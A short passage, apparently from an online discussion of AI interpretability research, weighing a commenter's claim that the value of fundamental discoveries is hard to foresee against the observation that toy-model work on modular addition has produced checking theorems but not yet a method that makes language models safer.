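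A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Work on modular addition partly fits this argument, because analyzing a toy network led to theorems that can now serve as an independent check on interpretability methods. But the work has not yet led to a method that makes a language model safer, which is the result the pragmatic camp cares about.
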